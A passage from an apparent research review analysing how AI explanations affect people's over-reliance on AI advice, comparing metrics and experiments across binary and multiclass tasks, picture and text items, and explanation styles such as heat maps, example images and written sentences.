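People usually have a first answer of their own, and participants in the bird experiment also had reference pictures. But they still need more help from an explanation when there are many possible answers. Someone who sees a flaw in the AI's reasoning about a hotel review can correct a wrong label by switching to the only other one, but with many species they must also work out which one is right. An explanation could therefore reduce over-reliance in the bird task without making anyone more accurate, because people might replace the AI's wrong species with another wrong one.

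The error recovery rate is also harder to interpret when there are more answers. In a binary task, it equals 100% minus the simple measure of over-reliance. In a multiclass task, it can be lower, because some people reject the AI's wrong answer and then choose another wrong one. In the law-school experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, which had four options per question, explanations raised the error recovery rate by 20 points. Participants may have rejected more of the wrong answers, or chosen better among the other three options. The researchers had asked ChatGPT-5 to comment briefly on every option, so the explanations may have helped with both.

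### The same behaviour, counted differently

In the invented 12-trial example, the participant got wrong advice on 5 trials. Their first answer was right on 3 of these, and they kept it on 2 of those 3. On the remaining 2 trials, the participant's first answer and the AI's advice were both wrong. In a binary task, these two wrong answers must be the same, but with more than two species to choose from, they may differ.

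| What happens on those 2 trials | Over-reliance (simple measure) | RSR | Error recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both first answers match the AI's, as they must in a binary task | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| One matches, and the person keeps their own answer on the other | 2 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| One matches, and the person switches to the AI's answer on the other | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

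A participant who keeps a wrong answer different from the AI's has an over-reliance of 40%, compared with 60% in the binary task, even though they are no better at resisting the AI when they know the right answer. The figure is lower only because a participant's wrong answer is less likely to match the AI's by chance when there are more possible wrong answers.

A person can switch from one wrong answer to the AI's different wrong answer only in a multiclass task. The person has followed bad advice, but RSR stays at 2/3 because it covers only cases where the first answer was right. Accuracy doesn't change either. The switch can still do harm if some mistakes are worse than others, as when a doctor replaces one wrong diagnosis with another that leads to a more dangerous treatment. Casolin and colleagues acknowledge that existing frameworks view correctness "through a binary lens". Among the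 eight combinations of right and wrong answers, all these cases fall under "wrong, wrong, wrong", which counts as over-reliance in the simple view. A researcher who recorded only whether each answer was right would therefore report 3 of 5 in every row of the table, even where the participant had rejected the AI's answer.

The same problem affects comparisons between groups. Suppose that when the AI is wrong, people are right at first 60% of the time, and that they switch to the AI's answer in 30% of disagreements. Suppose also that nobody changes an answer that already matches the AI's. Then over-reliance is:

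Two answers: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1 = 58%

Five answers: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.3) = 37%

The 0.25 is the chance that two mistakes match when people's mistakes are spread evenly over four wrong answers. If an explanation makes people switch in 40% of disagreements instead of 30%, over-reliance rises by 6 points with two answers and by 9 points with five. The explanation affects people equally in both tasks, but its effect appears 50% larger in the five-answer task.

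Mistakes are rarely spread evenly across the possible answers. If a photograph shows one of two nearly identical sparrow species, people and the AI will tend to confuse the same two, so a task with twenty species may in effect be a choice between two. The number of possible answers can therefore overstate how much a task differs from a binary one.

RSR avoids the problem of matching mistakes, but lucky guesses affect it. Suppose people working alone are right 60% of the time on each of two tasks. In a binary task, they know the answer to 20% of the items and guess the rest, getting half of those right. In a task with five possible answers, they must know 50% of the items to reach the same accuracy, because only one guess in five succeeds. If people always keep answers they know and keep half of their guesses, RSR is 67% in the binary task and 92% in the five-answer task. This may partly explain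 why RSR without explanations was lower on hotel reviews (72%) than on birds (89%).

If an explanation then leads people to keep only 30% of their guesses, RSR falls by 13 points in the binary task but only 3 points with five answers, whereas the simple measure showed a larger effect in the multiclass task. The number of answers can therefore make the same influence look larger or smaller, depending on the measure, but it does not turn an increase in over-reliance into a decrease. That would require people to respond to explanations differently in the two kinds of task.

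### Judging one answer or choosing among four

Some experiments with pictures varied the kind of answer participants had to give. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, compared four kinds of visual explanation in 19 small studies with 50 crowd workers each. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw four possible predictions for the same picture, each with its own explanation, and picked the correct one. The AI had learned to distinguish 200 bird species, but the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to use the explanations.

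Two of the methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heat maps. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small patches of the picture, so its heat maps show the evidence it used. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the picture to patches from training photographs, and ProtoTree arranges these comparisons in a decision tree. The table shows the results for birds. Chance is 50% in the one-prediction task and 25% in the four-prediction task.

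| Explanation | Accepted a right prediction | Accepted a wrong prediction | Picked the correct one of four, AI right | Picked the correct one of four, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | Not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | Not tested |

When participants judged one prediction at a time, they accepted more than half of the wrong ones with every method. When they chose among four species, people who saw Grad-CAM heat maps found the correct one 71% of the time if the AI was right, but did no better than chance if it was wrong. When asked which species the AI had chosen, participants identified its wrong choices 54% of the time. The heat maps apparently helped people find the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct. In further studies with everyday objects,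 people with Grad-CAM similarly picked the correct answer 51% of the time when the AI was right and 30% when it was wrong.

Heat maps were not much better at exposing errors when participants saw several answers side by side. The rate of over-reliance can't be measured in the four-answer task because participants did not know which answer the AI was suggesting. There was also no group without explanations, which would have had nothing to judge by because the species names were hidden. The high acceptance of wrong predictions may therefore reflect a general willingness to say yes.

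*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) raises a further objection to the results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. The HIVE studies divided the patches by species and hid how much each one counted, so participants did not see how these networks reach an answer. This objection does not apply to the heat maps.

### Accepting or rejecting one label out of many

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) included a comparison group that saw no explanations. They showed people a photograph with the AI's label and confidence score and asked whether the label was correct. One experiment used ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of everyday objects and animals, and the other used 120 dog breeds. After screening, the first experiment had 161 participants and the second had 159.

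Participants always had two possible answers, although the AI had chosen its label for each photograph from many. If the label was wrong, they only had to reject it, as with the hotel reviews, and didn't have to name the correct breed. Before each photograph, they read a short definition of the label and saw three correct examples of it. They got no feedback after the five practice questions.

One group saw only the label and the confidence score. The others also saw one of four kinds of picture:

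- A Grad-CAM heat map.
- A heat map from a method called extremal perturbation, which searches for the part of the photograph that most supports the AI's label.
- A heat map from a separate program that marks the most prominent object and takes no account of the AI's decision.
- The three most similar training photographs with the same label.

The table gives the results for ordinary photographs, of which the researchers had chosen equal numbers with right and wrong labels.

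| Shown with the label and score | Everyday: right labels accepted | Everyday: wrong labels accepted | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 85.6% | 39.2% | 75.1% | 58.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 77.9% | 60.5% |
| Extremal perturbation | 86.7% | 39.7% | 79.0% | 67.5% |
| Prominent object | 83.8% | 39.6% | 71.2% | 53.8% |
| Similar photographs | 89.3% | 36.7% | 79.6% | 67.0% |

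On the dog pictures, extremal perturbation and similar photographs each raised over-reliance by about 9 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points in a rough calculation that treats all the answers as independent. Most of the change was in how ready people were to accept a label. With similar photographs, c, which measures this readiness, fell from −0.44 to −0.63 (lower means more ready to accept), while d′, which measures the ability to tell right labels from wrong ones, fell only from 0.47 to 0.39. On the everyday pictures, no explanation had a clear effect on over-reliance, though similar photographs may have reduced it slightly.

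People chose between two answers in both experiments, so the number of answers available to them cannot explain this contrast. The number of categories the AI could choose from does not explain it well either. The effect was larger with 120 categories than with 1,000, the opposite of what we would expect if having more categories led explanations to cause more over-reliance. However, the evidence for a real difference between the two experiments is modest. For similar photographs, the two effects differ by 11 points, barely more than the margin of error for that difference.

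Nguyen and colleagues point out that most people know everyday objects better than dog breeds. Familiarity with the particular category made little difference within each experiment, however. In the dog group without explanations, people were right on 61.9% of the photographs with a label they said they knew and 61.6% of those with a label they didn't. (These figures include photographs that the researchers had altered to fool the AI.)

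Resemblance between the categories may matter more than the number of possible answers. If the AI mistakes a bee-eater for a lorikeet, a colourful parrot, example photographs of lorikeets make the error obvious. But photographs of the wrong dog breed often look almost identical to the right one, so they seem to confirm the AI's mistake. This explanation fits the bird experiment, where examples also increased over-reliance. If resemblance is the cause, examples should also increase over-reliance in a task with only two possible answers, when both are similar breeds.

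The extra acceptance could help when most of the AI's labels were right, as they were in the original collection of dog photographs. The researchers estimated that, on photographs in the proportions found in that collection, people shown similar photographs would be 82.9% accurate. This was higher than with any other support and slightly above the 81.1% for a rule that automatically accepted labels when the AI was confident enough. People shown similar photographs had accepted 97% of the right labels about which the AI was very confident, compared with 87% for people who saw only the score. On the photographs chosen for the experiment, half of which had wrong labels, accepting more labels did not improve accuracy.

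### Sixteen answers without explanations

Having many possible answers does not in itself lead people to follow an AI blindly. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022), 132 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. For three-quarters of the 256 photographs, participants saw the AI's suggestions from the start, with darker green for categories it rated more likely. They got feedback after every photograph. A third of the participants worked with an AI less accurate than people, a third with one about as accurate and a third with a more accurate one.

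The AI's help made people more accurate in all three groups, and the group with the weakest AI was more accurate than that AI alone. Accuracy came close to a theoretical limit that counts a photograph as correct if either the person alone or the AI would have got it right. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues conclude that participants showed no automation bias. They suggest this is because people are good at recognizing everyday things, had to think about how sure they were, and learned from the feedback.

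This test of automation bias was lenient because the researchers compared participants' accuracy with that of someone who always took the AI's top answer. A participant could accept many wrong answers and still have a different accuracy. The shading also made it easier to correct the AI's errors. A blind guess among the other 15 categories would be right 7% of the time, but when the AI's confidence was low, the shading showed which alternatives it rated as likely.

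The same team then used a judge-advisor design in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023). In this study, 135 people classified photographs from the same 16 categories before and after seeing the AI's advice. About half saw the shaded categories, and the others saw only the AI's top answer.

| AI's accuracy | Change in odds of switching when people saw its confidence | Change in odds of a correct final answer |
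|---|---|---|
| Below people's | +56% | −23% |
| About equal to people's | +41% | No significant change |
| Above people's | −30% | +14% |

The pictures and the 16 possible answers stayed the same throughout, yet the same confidence display made people change their answers more often with one AI and less often with another. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that the weakest AI's confidence scores were misleading because they matched its accuracy least well. These figures do not measure over-reliance directly, since they combine switches after right and wrong advice. The display also gave no reasons for the AI's advice.

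### Two differences at once

The next table sorts the main experiments by the kind of item and the number of possible answers. It leaves out the maze experiments, which involve no classification.

| | Binary | Multiclass |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Cabitza and colleagues (knee scans, spine X-rays); Nguyen and colleagues (labels for objects and dogs); Kim, Meister and colleagues (one prediction) | Casolin and colleagues (birds); Cabitza and colleagues (ECG traces); *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (visual puzzles); Tejeda Lemus and colleagues (noisy photographs); Kim, Meister and colleagues (four predictions) |
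| Text | Schemmer and colleagues, Haduong and Smith (hotel reviews); Bansal and colleagues (beer and book reviews); Si and colleagues, Warren and colleagues (claims); Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (factual questions) | Bansal and colleagues, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (law-school questions); Chen and colleagues (biographies) |

Many of these experiments cannot show what an explanation added to the AI's answer, so the cells hold less evidence than readers might assume from the number of studies. The evidence is thinnest for texts with several possible answers. The two law-school experiments compared advice with and without explanations, but neither used highlighting. Chen and colleagues highlighted words in biographies but had no group that saw only the AI's prediction. This cell therefore has no controlled test of feature highlighting, the kind of explanation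 behind the proposed reconciliation. For binary image tasks, the knee study had only 12 radiologists, and Nguyen and colleagues asked people to judge a label instead of choosing between two categories.

The hotel and bird experiments are in opposite corners of the table. Going from one to the other changes both the kind of item and the number of answers, so their results cannot show which of the two matters. The effect of highlighting on RAIR was 17.3 points lower for birds than for hotel reviews. If M is the part due to using images and C the part due to having more answers, and nothing else differed, then:

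M + C = −17.3

The whole difference could come from the images (M = −17.3, C = 0) or from the number of answers (M = 0, C = −17.3). Images could also lower the effect by 30 points while additional answers raise it by 12.7. If the two influences simply add up, one comparable experiment on either images with fewer answers or texts with more answers would be enough to separate them. If the number of answers matters more for images than for texts, researchers would need experiments on all four combinations.

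Bansal and colleagues come closest to changing only the number of answers, since all their tasks used text and they tested them in much the same way. Their results pointed towards more over-reliance for beer reviews, which had two possible answers, and law-school questions, which had four, but towards less for book reviews, which also had two. Going from two answers to four therefore made less difference than going from beer reviews to book reviews. The law-school explanations came from people and the review highlights from LIME, so this comparison also changes more than the number of answers, but it doesn't support the idea that the number of answers determines whether explanations increase or reduce over-reliance.

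A cleaner test would show everyone the same bird photographs and the same AI suggestions, and randomly assign people to choose between two species or among eight, with or without highlighting. Researchers would need to record which species each person chose, not just whether the answer was right. They would also need confidence ratings for the first answers, because guesses are right far more often with two species than with eight, and people give up guesses more easily than answers they know.

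## Whether it matters that the item is a picture or a text

Casolin and colleagues also suggest that the form of the item may matter. Highlighting might help more with texts, because highlighted words have meaning on their own. But people can recheck a photograph in a second or two, which might make the AI's mistakes easier to catch in pictures. Few experiments have compared pictures and texts directly. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, cites a meta-analysis in which explanations worked better with text than with tables of data, but it did not compare either with pictures.

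### Handwritten digits and Yelp reviews

Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, ran almost the same experiment on pictures and on texts. In the picture study, 659 people looked at a handwritten digit and said which number it was. In the text study, 665 people read a review from the website Yelp and judged whether it was good, average or bad. Each person made only one decision, with the AI's answer on the screen from the start. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the answer alone or with one of three styles of explanation, which they named after kinds of reasoning distinguished by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce:

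- Inductive explanations showed three similar items from the training data, all in the category the AI had chosen. The person had to work out the general rule from these cases.
- Abductive explanations highlighted the parts of the item that counted most, using Grad-CAM for digits and LIME for reviews. The person had to find the likeliest reason for the AI's answer.
- Deductive explanations stated the features that were supposed to lead to the answer. For a digit, this was a computer-generated sentence, such as "it is represented as a straight line" for a 1. For a review, it was a chart of the ten most important words for each verdict, with their weights.

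In plainer terms, people saw similar examples, highlighting or stated features.

The researchers chose 24 digits and 24 reviews. Half were hard, meaning at most 40% of 30 pilot participants had recognized the digit, or at most 37% had judged the review correctly. The AI was right on half the items and certain about half of them. To measure its certainty, they ran the network 100 times with random parts switched off and checked how much its answers varied. The digit network is normally 99% accurate and the review classifier 78%, so participants saw far more errors than ordinary users would, especially on digits.

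Even these two studies differ in more than whether the item is a picture or a text. Participants chose among ten possible digits for the images but only three verdicts for the reviews, and those who judged reviews were older, at 36 on average compared with 27. Nobody answered before seeing the AI's answer, so RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated. Cau and colleagues measured agreement and accuracy instead.

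### Telling right advice from wrong

The results come as log-odds, which are easier to read as odds ratios. The odds of agreeing are the number of people who agree for each person who does not, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two situations:

Odds ratio = e^(difference in log-odds)

With digits, people's odds of agreeing with the AI were 14.7 times as high when it was right as when it was wrong (a log-odds difference of 2.685). If they had agreed with 30% of the wrong answers, for example, they would have agreed with 86% of the right ones. With reviews, the odds ratio was 0.97 (a log-odds difference of −0.031), so people agreed with wrong answers about as often as with right ones. The odds ratio for digits was about 15 times the one for reviews (95% interval 9 to 26), too large a gap to be plausibly due to chance.

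People spotted the AI's errors much more easily on these digits than on these reviews, but the figures include people who saw no explanation, so they do not measure the effect of explanations. Cau and colleagues attribute the difference to overconfidence, which was more common with text. Among people who felt very confident, 92 of 215 (43%) were wrong about a hard digit, compared with 211 of 284 (74%) for a hard review. If they are right, people who read reviews trusted their own judgment and took little notice of the AI.

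The way the researchers scored the reviews suggests another explanation. They counted a review as bad if its writer had given one or two stars, average for three, and good for four or five. A reader could have good reason to be sure that a grumbling review was bad and still be marked wrong because its writer gave three stars. Confident readers of hard reviews were right only 26% of the time, less often than if they had guessed among the three verdicts. Many of them probably read the reviews in the same way, and the stars contradicted them. The classifier also used only the text. If it made the same mistakes, people would have agreed with its wrong answers without relying on it. We can't tell whether this happened without knowing what people answered before they saw the classifier's verdict.

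Participants who had seen an explanation also ranked what had helped them most. In both studies, they ranked the digit or review itself first. With digits, they ranked the AI's answer second when it was right and the explanation second when the answer was wrong. With reviews, they ranked the explanation second either way. But a ranking does not measure how much the explanation helped, and people do not always know what influenced them.

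### What the explanations changed

The next table compares each style of explanation with the AI's answer alone. A figure above 1 means people agreed with the AI more often when they saw the explanation. The brackets give 95% intervals, which are rough for the three figures close to 1.

| Explanation | AI's answer | Digits | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar examples | Certain | 3.8 (1.7 to 8.5) | 1.1 (0.6 to 2.2) |
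| Similar examples | Uncertain | 3.7 (1.6 to 8.1) | 2.8 (1.5 to 5.4) |
| Highlighting | Certain | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.6) | 0.4 (0.2 to 0.8) |
| Highlighting | Uncertain | 5.3 (2.3 to 11.9) | 5.1 (2.7 to 9.6) |
| Stated features | Certain | 1.0 (0.5 to 2.1) | 1.0 (0.5 to 2.0) |
| Stated features | Uncertain | 1.4 (0.7 to 3.0) | 2.7 (1.5 to 5.1) |

Highlighting had nearly the same effect on digits and reviews. In both studies it made people agree with the AI less often when the AI was certain and more often when it was uncertain, the opposite of what a designer would want. Cau and colleagues have no explanation for this. Highlighting probably did not work by revealing the AI's uncertainty, because few people noticed it. When the AI was uncertain, only 22% of the people who saw an explanation in either study thought the AI was not very confident.

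Similar examples raised agreement in both studies, and Cau and colleagues conclude that they persuade people consistently with both pictures and texts. But examples made hardly any difference when the AI was certain about a review. This is the only one of the six rows in which the gap between digits and reviews is larger than its margin of error. There is about a one in four chance of finding at least one such gap among six rows even if the form of the item makes no difference.

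The data support fewer differences between the two studies than a first reading suggests. When the AI was uncertain, stated features significantly raised agreement on reviews but not on digits. Andrew Gelman, a statistician, warns in *the difference* (2005) against drawing conclusions from such a contrast, because the difference between a significant effect and a non-significant one may itself be due to chance. Researchers have to compare the two effects directly, but *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found that those who could have tested whether a treatment worked differently in males and females did so only 29% of the time. For stated features, the direct comparison shows no clear difference between digits and reviews. Cau and colleagues describe the effect as negative for digits and positive for reviews, but the negative result comes from a comparison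 with highlighting. Compared with no explanation, both estimates are positive.

The direct comparison does show differences in accuracy. When the AI was certain, similar examples cut the odds of a right answer on digits to about a fifth (odds ratio 0.2, interval 0.1 to 0.5). On reviews the odds ratio was 1.6 (0.8 to 3.0). When the AI was uncertain, examples raised the odds of a right answer on digits (odds ratio 2.9, interval 1.2 to 6.7) but not on reviews (0.9, interval 0.5 to 1.7). These results don't support any simple rule about pictures and texts, because examples did more harm with pictures when the AI was certain and more good when it was uncertain.

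Among the digits the AI got wrong, Cau and colleagues report tests only for those it classified with high certainty. People who saw similar digits as an explanation had about one-eighth the odds of a right answer of people who saw no explanation. Examples also increased over-reliance in the experiments on birds and dog breeds. People who saw heat maps had about 38 times the odds of those who saw similar digits, or nearly five times the odds of those who saw no explanation. If these estimates are sound, two kinds of visual explanation had opposite effects on the same task.

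But the estimates rest on very few pictures. Each style of explanation had its own set of eight digits, and the AI was both certain and wrong on only two in each set. The results for similar examples and for heat maps therefore come from two digits each. People without explanations saw digits drawn from all 24. If one of the heat-map digits looked obviously different from the AI's answer, people would have rejected that answer with or without a heat map. The intervals account for the number of people in the study but not the small number of items, so they are too narrow for digits or reviews in general. The pattern for highlighting is less likely to be an accident because it appeared with two separate sets of items.

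### Photographs and specifications of the same car

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports an experiment in which every participant used both pictures and text. The 240 participants had all bought or evaluated a used car before. Each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high, using photographs of each car and a list of facts such as its mileage, registration year and equipment. Three car experts had decided the correct answers.

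OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave overall advice on each car, and the researchers chose the 16 cars so that its advice was right on 12. Half the participants also read explanations, which raised acceptance of right advice without measurably improving people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. Separately, the researchers showed half the participants two more verdicts from the same model, one based on the photographs and asking price and the other on the specifications and asking price.

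| Verdicts from photographs and specifications | What people saw | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Overall advice only | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| Agreed | Separate verdicts too | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Disagreed | Overall advice only | 68.8% | 53.8% |
| Disagreed | Separate verdicts too | 69.4% | 53.3% |

When the two verdicts agreed, showing them made people accept both right and wrong advice more often, and over-reliance rose by 12.5 points. People seem to have taken the agreement as confirmation, but the researchers had arranged for the overall advice to be right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. One model had also produced both verdicts, so they were not independent opinions. By the averages in the table, d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, was 0.23 without the separate verdicts and 0.17 with them.

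Participants who could see that the photographs and the specifications pointed to different answers accepted the overall advice as often as those who could not. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* offers two possible reasons. Nobody had told participants that disagreement might be a warning, and because the verdicts from photographs tended to favour "reasonable", a conflict with the specifications may not have seemed very informative.

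This experiment included both pictures and written information, but it can't show whether explanations work differently with each, because no group saw an explanation of the photographs alone or of the specifications alone. The explanations were also all in sentences, including those describing a car's visible condition, and the specifications are closer to a table of data than to a text like a hotel review.

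### Visual puzzles and logic questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows a sharper contrast between visual and verbal tasks. The paper, which has also appeared as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, includes the law-school experiment in which explanations raised both acceptance of correct advice and the error recovery rate. The visual task used RAVEN puzzles, which show a grid of abstract shapes with one panel missing. The person works out the pattern and chooses the missing panel from eight options.

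The participants were science and engineering students, 100 for the puzzles and 80 for the logic questions, divided into groups of 20. Each student answered ten questions and earned money for every right answer. In every group with AI help, the AI was right on six of the ten. Some groups saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw an explanation or the probability the AI assigned to each option.

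| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Error recovery rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions | Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions | Language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions | Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
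| Logic questions | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, students who saw language-model explanations corrected 13 of the AI's 80 errors, while students who saw probabilities corrected 30. This suggests that fluent explanations made the errors harder to notice, but the differences in error recovery across all four groups with AI help fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055).

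The puzzle groups also used different AI systems. The explanations and answers came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on these puzzles. Cohen and colleagues chose the ten puzzles for each group separately, so that each system would be right on six. Claude's wrong answers may have been more tempting than DCNet's, or the puzzles it got wrong may have been harder. The probabilities also pointed to other likely answers, which is useful to someone who rejects the AI's choice and has seven options left.

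A smaller experiment with 27 students avoids some of these problems because each student answered each puzzle three times, first alone, then after seeing the AI's choice, and finally after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy went from 37.0% to 49.8% and then to 48.8%. Confidence hardly changed after the AI's choice but rose after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. When the AI was wrong, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. The explanations made students more confident without measurably increasing over-reliance. However, students inclined to follow the AI may have switched before the explanation appeared, as in the ECG study.

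On the logic questions, language-model explanations did much better. Students who read them were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%, and they had the highest error recovery rate. However, Cohen and colleagues report the same test value (22.30) and effect size for error recovery as for accuracy. The two measures are very unlikely to match so exactly, so one of the results is probably a copying mistake.

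The published rates suggest that the printed value is for accuracy. In a rough calculation that treats all the answers as independent, the four groups differ clearly in accuracy, but the difference in error recovery is only borderline (p of about 0.07). Language-model explanations raised error recovery by 20 points compared with the AI's answer alone (margin of error about 15 points). The explanations probably helped students catch errors, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they raised accuracy.

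Cohen and colleagues have made their paper's claims more cautious. According to a SmarterArticles blog post, *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), they first called the paper *The Persuasion Paradox* and wrote in its abstract that fluent explanations systematically increase people's confidence in AI and their reliance on it. In a revision on 18 August 2026, they changed the title and dropped that claim. They now conclude that no single kind of support works best everywhere.

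Their conclusion that the effect depends on the task requires a direct comparison of the two effects, since a significant result on the logic questions and a non-significant one on the puzzles do not establish it. For accuracy, that comparison supports the conclusion. Language-model explanations raised accuracy on the logic questions by 24 points compared with the AI's answer alone. On the puzzles, they changed accuracy by at most 3.5 points in either direction, because the group that saw only the AI's answer was between 53.5% and 60.5% accurate. The two effects therefore differ by at least 20 points, with a roughly calculated margin of error of about 14 points. Some difference between the experiments changed the effect, but it was not necessarily that one task was visual and the other verbal.

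### Matching the explanation to the task

Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations work better when they have the same format as the task, which they call representational alignment. Solving a RAVEN puzzle means picturing shapes and the relations between them, so someone who reads that the number of dots increases along each row has to turn those words back into an image before checking the claim. An explanation of a logic question is in words, like the question, so the reader can compare it with the original argument line by line.

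This idea fits the cost-benefit account of Vasconcelos and colleagues, because translating between words and pictures makes checking harder. The best support comes from their maze experiments, where people accepted more wrong suggestions with written routes than with highlighted ones, although that comparison was not fully randomized. A written route is also an especially awkward explanation, because readers have to keep their place in the maze while following a list of turns.

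Heat maps share the visual format of the RAVEN puzzles, but this was not enough to make them work better than words. Cohen and colleagues made heat maps by covering small parts of each panel and recording how much DCNet's score for its answer changed. Students who saw them were not significantly more accurate than those who read written explanations. They rated their understanding of the heat maps 3.52 out of 5, compared with 4.10 for the written explanations, although ratings of understanding did not differ significantly between the groups. The heat maps showed which parts of the puzzle affected the network's score but not the rule that connects the shapes, which a student needs to check an answer.

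The results on the logic questions support the same conclusion. Students were 17 points more accurate with the language model's explanations than with the experts', although both were in words. The expert explanations, from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, gave reasons for one answer, while the language model's discussed all four options. On the puzzles, Cohen and colleagues asked Claude to explain only the option it picked as best. The language-model explanations for the two tasks therefore differed in what they covered as well as in whether they matched the task's format.

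Cau and colleagues' digit study also allows a comparison of formats within one task, because it used two kinds of picture, similar digits and heat maps, as well as a sentence stating features. When the AI was certain, similar digits multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.2 compared with no explanation, the sentence by 0.3, and heat maps by about 0.9. The sentence therefore did slightly better than similar digits but worse than heat maps. These figures come from only four digits for each style, but they do not suggest that matching the explanation's format to the item's protects people from the AI's errors.

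Several other differences could explain why language-model explanations helped on the logic questions but not on the puzzles. Cohen and colleagues mention that the models differed in ability and the explanations in quality. The puzzles were also very hard for these students, who got only 24.6% right working alone. A student who cannot find the pattern has little to compare an explanation with, whatever its format. The puzzles also had eight options instead of four, which makes the AI's errors harder to correct. In both tasks, unlike with hotel reviews, the correct answer follows from information on the page, so neither is ordinary classification.

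A shared format also cannot explain why results differed between the two experiments that led Casolin and colleagues to their suggestion. Both used highlighting in the same format as the item, but highlighting was associated with higher RAIR on hotel reviews and lower RAIR on birds.

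## Whether the style and correctness of the explanation matter more

Experiments on pictures also disagree: some explanations have made people accept more of the AI's mistakes and others fewer, so something other than whether the item is a picture or a text must affect the result. Two possible factors are the explanation's style, such as a heat map or a written sentence, and its correctness. An AI can name the right bird but describe it wrongly, or name the wrong bird and support the name with true details. If style and correctness change the result when every item is a picture, a difference between picture and text experiments may come from the explanations the researchers happened to use.

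### Heat maps and sentences on the same X-rays

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, asked 85 doctors and medical students to read chest X-rays. The researchers mainly sought people who were trained to read such images but were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, participants read some background on the patient and the AI's suggestion of one finding, such as pneumonia. They then said whether the finding was definitely present, maybe present or not present.

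Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's suggestion alone, with a Grad-CAM heat map, with a written explanation, and with both. A model trained on doctors' radiology reports wrote the explanations, so they read like a radiologist's notes on where a finding was and how certain it looked. The same classifier made every suggestion and was right on 70% of the X-rays, but the researchers told participants that each condition used a different AI.

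When the AI was wrong, people with only written explanations were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than people with both kinds, and 6.2 points less accurate than people with only heat maps. Because the question was effectively yes-or-no, being less accurate in these cases also meant over-relying more on the AI. Across all suggestions, right and wrong, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions.

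Participants agreed with the AI on 67.3% of the X-rays that came with a written explanation, 3.5 points above the 63.8% average for the other kinds. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the total, so a rise of about 7 points in agreement with them accounts for about 2 of those 3.5 points. The rest corresponds to a rise of only about 2 points in agreement with right suggestions. This is a rough estimate, but most of the extra agreement seems to have been with wrong advice. In the experiment with the fictional model Theta, by contrast, written explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers by similar amounts.

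The figures for all wrong suggestions compare written explanations with visual ones, so they do not show that written explanations caused more over-reliance than the AI's suggestion alone. Kayser and colleagues report a significant difference from the suggestion alone only when the suggestion was wrong but its explanation was comparatively accurate. In those cases, people were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI when they had read a written explanation than when they had seen only the suggestion.

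Participants liked the written explanations best and the heat maps least. They judged the AI with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the AI with written explanations, although the suggestions were of the same quality. This fits the heuristic account, in which people treat an explanation as a sign of competence. But they did read the explanations, taking 42.8 seconds per X-ray with written explanations and 36.0 seconds with the suggestion alone.

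### True explanations of wrong suggestions

Three expert radiologists had rated the factual correctness of each explanation from 1 to 7. This rating is separate from whether the AI's suggestion was right. It also says nothing about whether the explanation reflects how the network reached its answer. Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations into a lower-rated and a higher-rated half, which gives four combinations:

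| AI's suggestion | Explanation | Name for the combination | Example of the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Lower-rated | Revealing | Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) |
| Wrong | Higher-rated | Misleading | Alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs) |
| Right | Lower-rated | Confusing | Aspiration (inhaled food or fluid) |
| Right | Higher-rated | Convincing | Pneumonia |

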